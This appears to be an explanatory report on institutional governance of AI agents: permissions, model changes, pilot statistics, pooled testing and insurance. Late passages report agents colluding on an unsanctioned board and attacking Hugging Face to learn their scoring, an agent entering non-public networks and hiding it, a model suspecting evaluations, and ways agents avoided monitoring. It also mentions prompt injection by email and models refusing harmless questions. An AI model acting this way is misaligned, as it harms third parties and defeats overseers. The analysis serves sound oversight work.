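By default, an agent uses its owner's account and permissions, as the University of Vermont warns its staff. If the agent deletes 400 files, the log will show that the employee deleted them, and the IT department cannot shut out the agent without also locking out the employee. An agent with its own account leaves its own record, and staff can switch it off separately.

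Imperial College London's *What Does an OpenClaw Strategy Look Like for Higher Education?* accepts the security concerns but argues that an outright ban is ineffective, because Chinese developers released copies of OpenClaw in the same week as China's restrictions. Those releases show how quickly substitutes appear, but not that Chinese officials installed them. Helsinki's ban also covers copies. Its weakness is that it applies only to devices the university manages, so staff can still run an agent at home.

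### Approving permissions

Other universities have drawn the line in different places.

| University | Decision | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | Banned, with exceptions for research | OpenClaw and similar agents on managed devices |
| Mid Sweden | Banned | Three web browsers with agent functions, including on private devices used for work through university systems |
| Michigan State | Off unless IT approves a request | Links between ChatGPT and other companies' software |
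| SMU, in Texas | Allowed with public data only | Anthropic's agent, Claude Co-work |

Mid Sweden University's *Agentic AI browsers ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, and Dia are not permitted* exempts AI services that have no direct access to a user's browser, files or internal systems. The distinction is sensible, but a list of three browsers will soon be out of date. University of Kansas' *AI Agents* instead covers any AI that can access university networks, view what is on a screen or take actions for the user, including the agent modes in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. An employee using an already approved chatbot could turn on one of these modes without installing anything.

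Michigan State lets people use chatbots but controls what the chatbots can connect to. According to the software company ManageEngine, someone who wants to connect ChatGPT to Google Drive, for example, applies to the IT department, which checks the request for data security and policy compliance. SMU's *Using AI Tools with University Data* bases a tool's approval on how sensitive the data is, and warns that connecting a tool to other software may carry different risks from using the main product.

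Reviewers also have to consider permissions together. Suppose an agent can read incoming mail, open confidential files and send messages. Each permission may be reasonable, but together they let a stranger trick the agent by email into sending out the files. Removing any one of the three would prevent that attack. An agent with ten permissions that staff can turn on or off separately has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so a committee cannot test them all. The committee can start with no permissions and add only those a task needs, which security specialists call least privilege.

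A hypothetical clinic might want an agent to fill cancelled appointments. The agent would need to see the clinic's diary and waiting list, but not the patients' notes. It could move appointments but not delete them, and send messages from a fixed template. An Imprivata executive told Bettelheim that agents should have credentials that work only for a specified time. If the clinic's agent had access for 30 minutes each weekday, its credentials would work for 2.5 of the 168 hours in a week. That would make stolen credentials less useful, but it would not prevent mistakes during those 30 minutes.

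The same agent might later be able to answer patients' questions or order tests, and each new use would need its own decision. In October 2026, the American Medical Association published a framework that starts from the task. The framework's four questions focus on which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions, according to *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026).

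Wharton's *Agentic AI Guidelines* assume that users are accountable for whatever an agent does on their behalf. That gives users a reason to be careful, but they can only prevent a mistake if they notice it before the agent acts. The University of Missouri System's *Responsible Use of AI Tools* requires a person to review any action before the AI carries it out. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each review takes 30 seconds, reviewing them all takes 100 minutes, and a busy employee will probably start approving actions without reading them. It makes more sense to require approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files, paying money or sending data outside the organisation, and to check a sample of the rest. The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance* advises staff to consider whether an agent is the right tool if they cannot oversee it properly.

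### One name, several models

The model inside an agent can change while the agent's name and permissions stay the same. Even models that share a brand and version number can behave differently. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions and records how often they guess. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. The company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rate of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

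Carbon also answered more questions correctly. Combining the two results gives these approximate shares of all questions:

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48% | 58% |
| Wrong | 2% | 5% |
| No answer | 50% | 37% |

Carbon gave more than twice as many wrong answers, although it also answered more questions correctly. A research office might prefer Carbon because its staff can check the answers, while a pharmacy might prefer the model that more often responds "I don't know". An approved list that says only "Gemini", as the Chicago schools' list does, doesn't specify which model is approved. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) appeared on September 30, four weeks before the results for Carbon, so a committee that meets every three months could miss a model entirely.

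A model's settings also affect its reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably models answer questions that are easy for people. On its strictest measure, Carbon scored 80.5% at high reasoning effort but only 63.1% at low effort. This setting controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers, so a vendor that lowers it to save money could make its product much less reliable without changing the model. The researchers also had to leave out Gemini 3.5 Flash because Google had retired it and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A customer whose software still requested the old model would have received answers from a different one.

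An approval should record the exact model, the effort setting, the standing instructions and the permissions, and should lapse if any of them changes. The organisation can rerun a fixed set of past tasks before it approves the new combination. This process depends on the vendor giving notice of changes, which few small customers can insist on.

### Why a short pilot flatters

A pilot usually shows how often a tool succeeds when someone tries it once. Kelly and colleagues measured whether models keep succeeding when a question is repeated or changed slightly. They wrote 136 groups of four similar questions, asking, for example, how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They had each model answer every question six times, then estimated how often it would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 out of 16.

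The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they passed the 16-answer test for only 86% of the groups. Small differences between models also grew on the stricter test. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on the 16-answer test, although about four of those 29.4 points came from Claude refusing harmless questions.

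The 86% is higher than simple multiplication would suggest. The five models averaged 96.9% on a single try, so if their errors had been independent, the chance of 16 correct answers would have been

0.969¹⁶ ≈ 60%.

The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated in certain questions. Across the 18 models in the study, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right. A pilot needs varied tasks to find the first kind of failure and repeated tasks to find the second. Staff who try an agent once on each of 50 tasks may miss both kinds of failure.

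These percentages would not apply in a hospital or an office, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading images. The models also could not use tools, which might have helped them. Individual people answered 91% of the original questions correctly. Agents face an additional problem because one task can have many steps. If an agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each of 20 steps right and doesn't correct its mistakes, it will complete all 20 without an error only 82% of the time.

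### The rule of three

An organisation may test an agent many times and see no failures. Some simple statistics show how much that proves. Let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of independent tests. The chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would be only 5% likely. To find it, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and take logarithms:

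*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, the rule of thumb that also applied to Emory's 200 drafted replies. After 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may well be much lower, but the tests cannot rule out 100 failures in 10,000 uses. A single failure in 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

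A 1% failure rate would be excellent for an agent that suggests meeting times but terrible for one that changes drug doses. To bring the bound down to one failure in 10,000, an organisation would need to run 30,000 tests without a failure. If a person took five minutes to check each one, that would take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then.

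### What pooling can and cannot do

Hospitals could pool their test results without doing any extra testing. If 30 hospitals each ran 300 tests on the same agent and none found a failure, they would have 9,000 clean tests. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be 3/9,000, or about 0.03%, compared with 1% from one hospital's tests alone.

Pooling works only if the hospitals are testing the same combination of model and settings. If they run five combinations, with six hospitals on each, every combination has only 1,800 tests and a bound of 0.17%. The pooled figure is also an average. Patients and routines differ between hospitals, so one hospital could have a problem that the other 29 do not, and its own 300 tests would not rule out a failure rate of 1%.

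The tests also have to differ from one another. If all 30 hospitals use the same 300 cases, they repeat each case 30 times but learn nothing about cases missing from the list. In one group of spatial questions, Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 models failed the same one of the four versions. The models got that version wrong in 78 of 108 attempts (72%) and the other three in 11 of 324 (3%). Testers who used only those three would have concluded that the models could do the task fairly well. Buying from several vendors would not have helped much, because most of the models failed on the same version.

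A model might also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend. This does not prove the model would have acted differently in real use. But the rule of three is valid only if tests resemble real use, and running more tests cannot fix the problem if they do not.

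An organisation can reduce this risk by running the agent on real work without letting it act. Staff do the work as usual and compare what they did with what the agent proposed. Mass General Brigham tested its sepsis model similarly, by keeping the scores hidden. The method is less complete for an agent, because the agent's second step often depends on what happened after the first.

### Two incidents beyond the reach of ordinary tests

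The rule of three also assumes that nobody is trying to make the agent fail. An attacker may try thousands of inputs to find one that works, so a failure that happens by chance once in 100,000 uses can become certain.

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism (2026), Binance's own investigation found that the thieves had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that hijacking this tool, one of Binance's own, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

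An organisation could test such a tool on thousands of its employees' ordinary requests and learn little about how it responds to an attacker. Limits on permissions are more useful against attacks because they still apply when an attacker controls the tool. They might have restricted what Binance's attackers could reach, although people with months to plan might have found another way in.

The second incident involved no buyer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They mainly seemed to want to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents'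 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Hugging Face had not bought the agents or given them permissions, so it had no purchase or access request to refuse. Something similar may have happened in Australia last summer. Bettelheim cites a Cloud Security Alliance report that an OpenAI agent researching public health spending entered non-public parts of a government network and appeared to try to hide its activity.

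Hospitals and schools could require their AI vendors to report incidents like these, and could stop buying from a company whose own testing is unsafe. But either measure would take effect only after an incident and would not help its victims. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company's safeguards were inadequate and that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable.

### Certificates, shared tests, incident reports and insurance

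Outside certifiers could do some of the work that buyers cannot do alone, by examining a product once for all its customers. AI companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI work. Anthropic, for example, announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certification. But a hospital cannot learn from such a certificate how often an agent will fail. The vendor also normally pays for certification, which creates the same risk of leniency as with credit rating agencies.

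Closer inspection can find more. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes how two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks with deep access to the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and they found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run of its most capable models. This is good evidence that outsiders can improve a company's safety, but the company had to give them access. The findings describe the system as of July 21, so a certificate based on them would soon have needed renewing.

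Shared test laboratories would measure products directly. Public rankings already give buyers a basic version of this. Kelly and colleagues publish scores for leading models and keep 432 of their 544 questions private, which makes it harder for companies to train models on the answers. Most tests encourage models to guess by not penalising wrong answers, so Artificial Analysis (2025) designed its factual test to penalise them. A school district with no data scientists can use both sets of results for free. However, the tests cover models on their own, not agents with access to a particular district's files. Kelly and colleagues all work for Google and ranked its models, although an OpenAI model came first.

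In a 2024 *JAMA* article, Shah and colleagues proposed a national network of laboratories to test healthcare AI. Some Republican members of Congress objected that large health systems and technology companies could end up judging their competitors' products. The concern is fair, but hospitals could address it by publishing the test methods and letting vendors challenge the results. Keeping up with frequent model changes and reproducing each hospital's setting are harder problems for any central laboratory.

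Incident sharing is useful because customers use a product far more than they test it. Suppose an agent fails once in 10,000 uses. A hospital that uses it 1,000 times a month will see a failure about every ten months and may treat it as an isolated mistake. Thirty such hospitals will see about three a month between them. Even if staff notice and report only one failure in ten, the group will receive a report roughly every three months.

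In its guidance, the Joint Commission asks American hospitals to report AI safety incidents voluntarily. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack shows how much a detailed report can reveal, and any hospital that hears of the Otter case can check who is still on its old calendar invitations. But nobody can work out how often a tool fails from voluntary reports, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported or how many times people used the tool. Reports would be more useful if they named the model version and the agent's permissions, so that other customers could tell whether they had the same configuration.

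Insurers can attach conditions to coverage, as *Conformance as a Distribution* proposes. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that the start-up Armilla was offering policies through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than initially expected. Such a policy requires someone to measure performance at the start, and gives the insurer a reason to care when a model changes. Other insurers would rather avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

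Insurers have little past data for pricing an agent's mistakes, and they cannot assume that failures are independent. Car insurers can pay for accidents because only a few drivers crash on any one day. If 1,000 hospitals used the same agent, one faulty update could produce claims from all of them at once. Insurers also pay mainly when someone makes a claim, so they have less reason to look for unnoticed harm, such as when an agent cancels an appointment that the patient never knew about.
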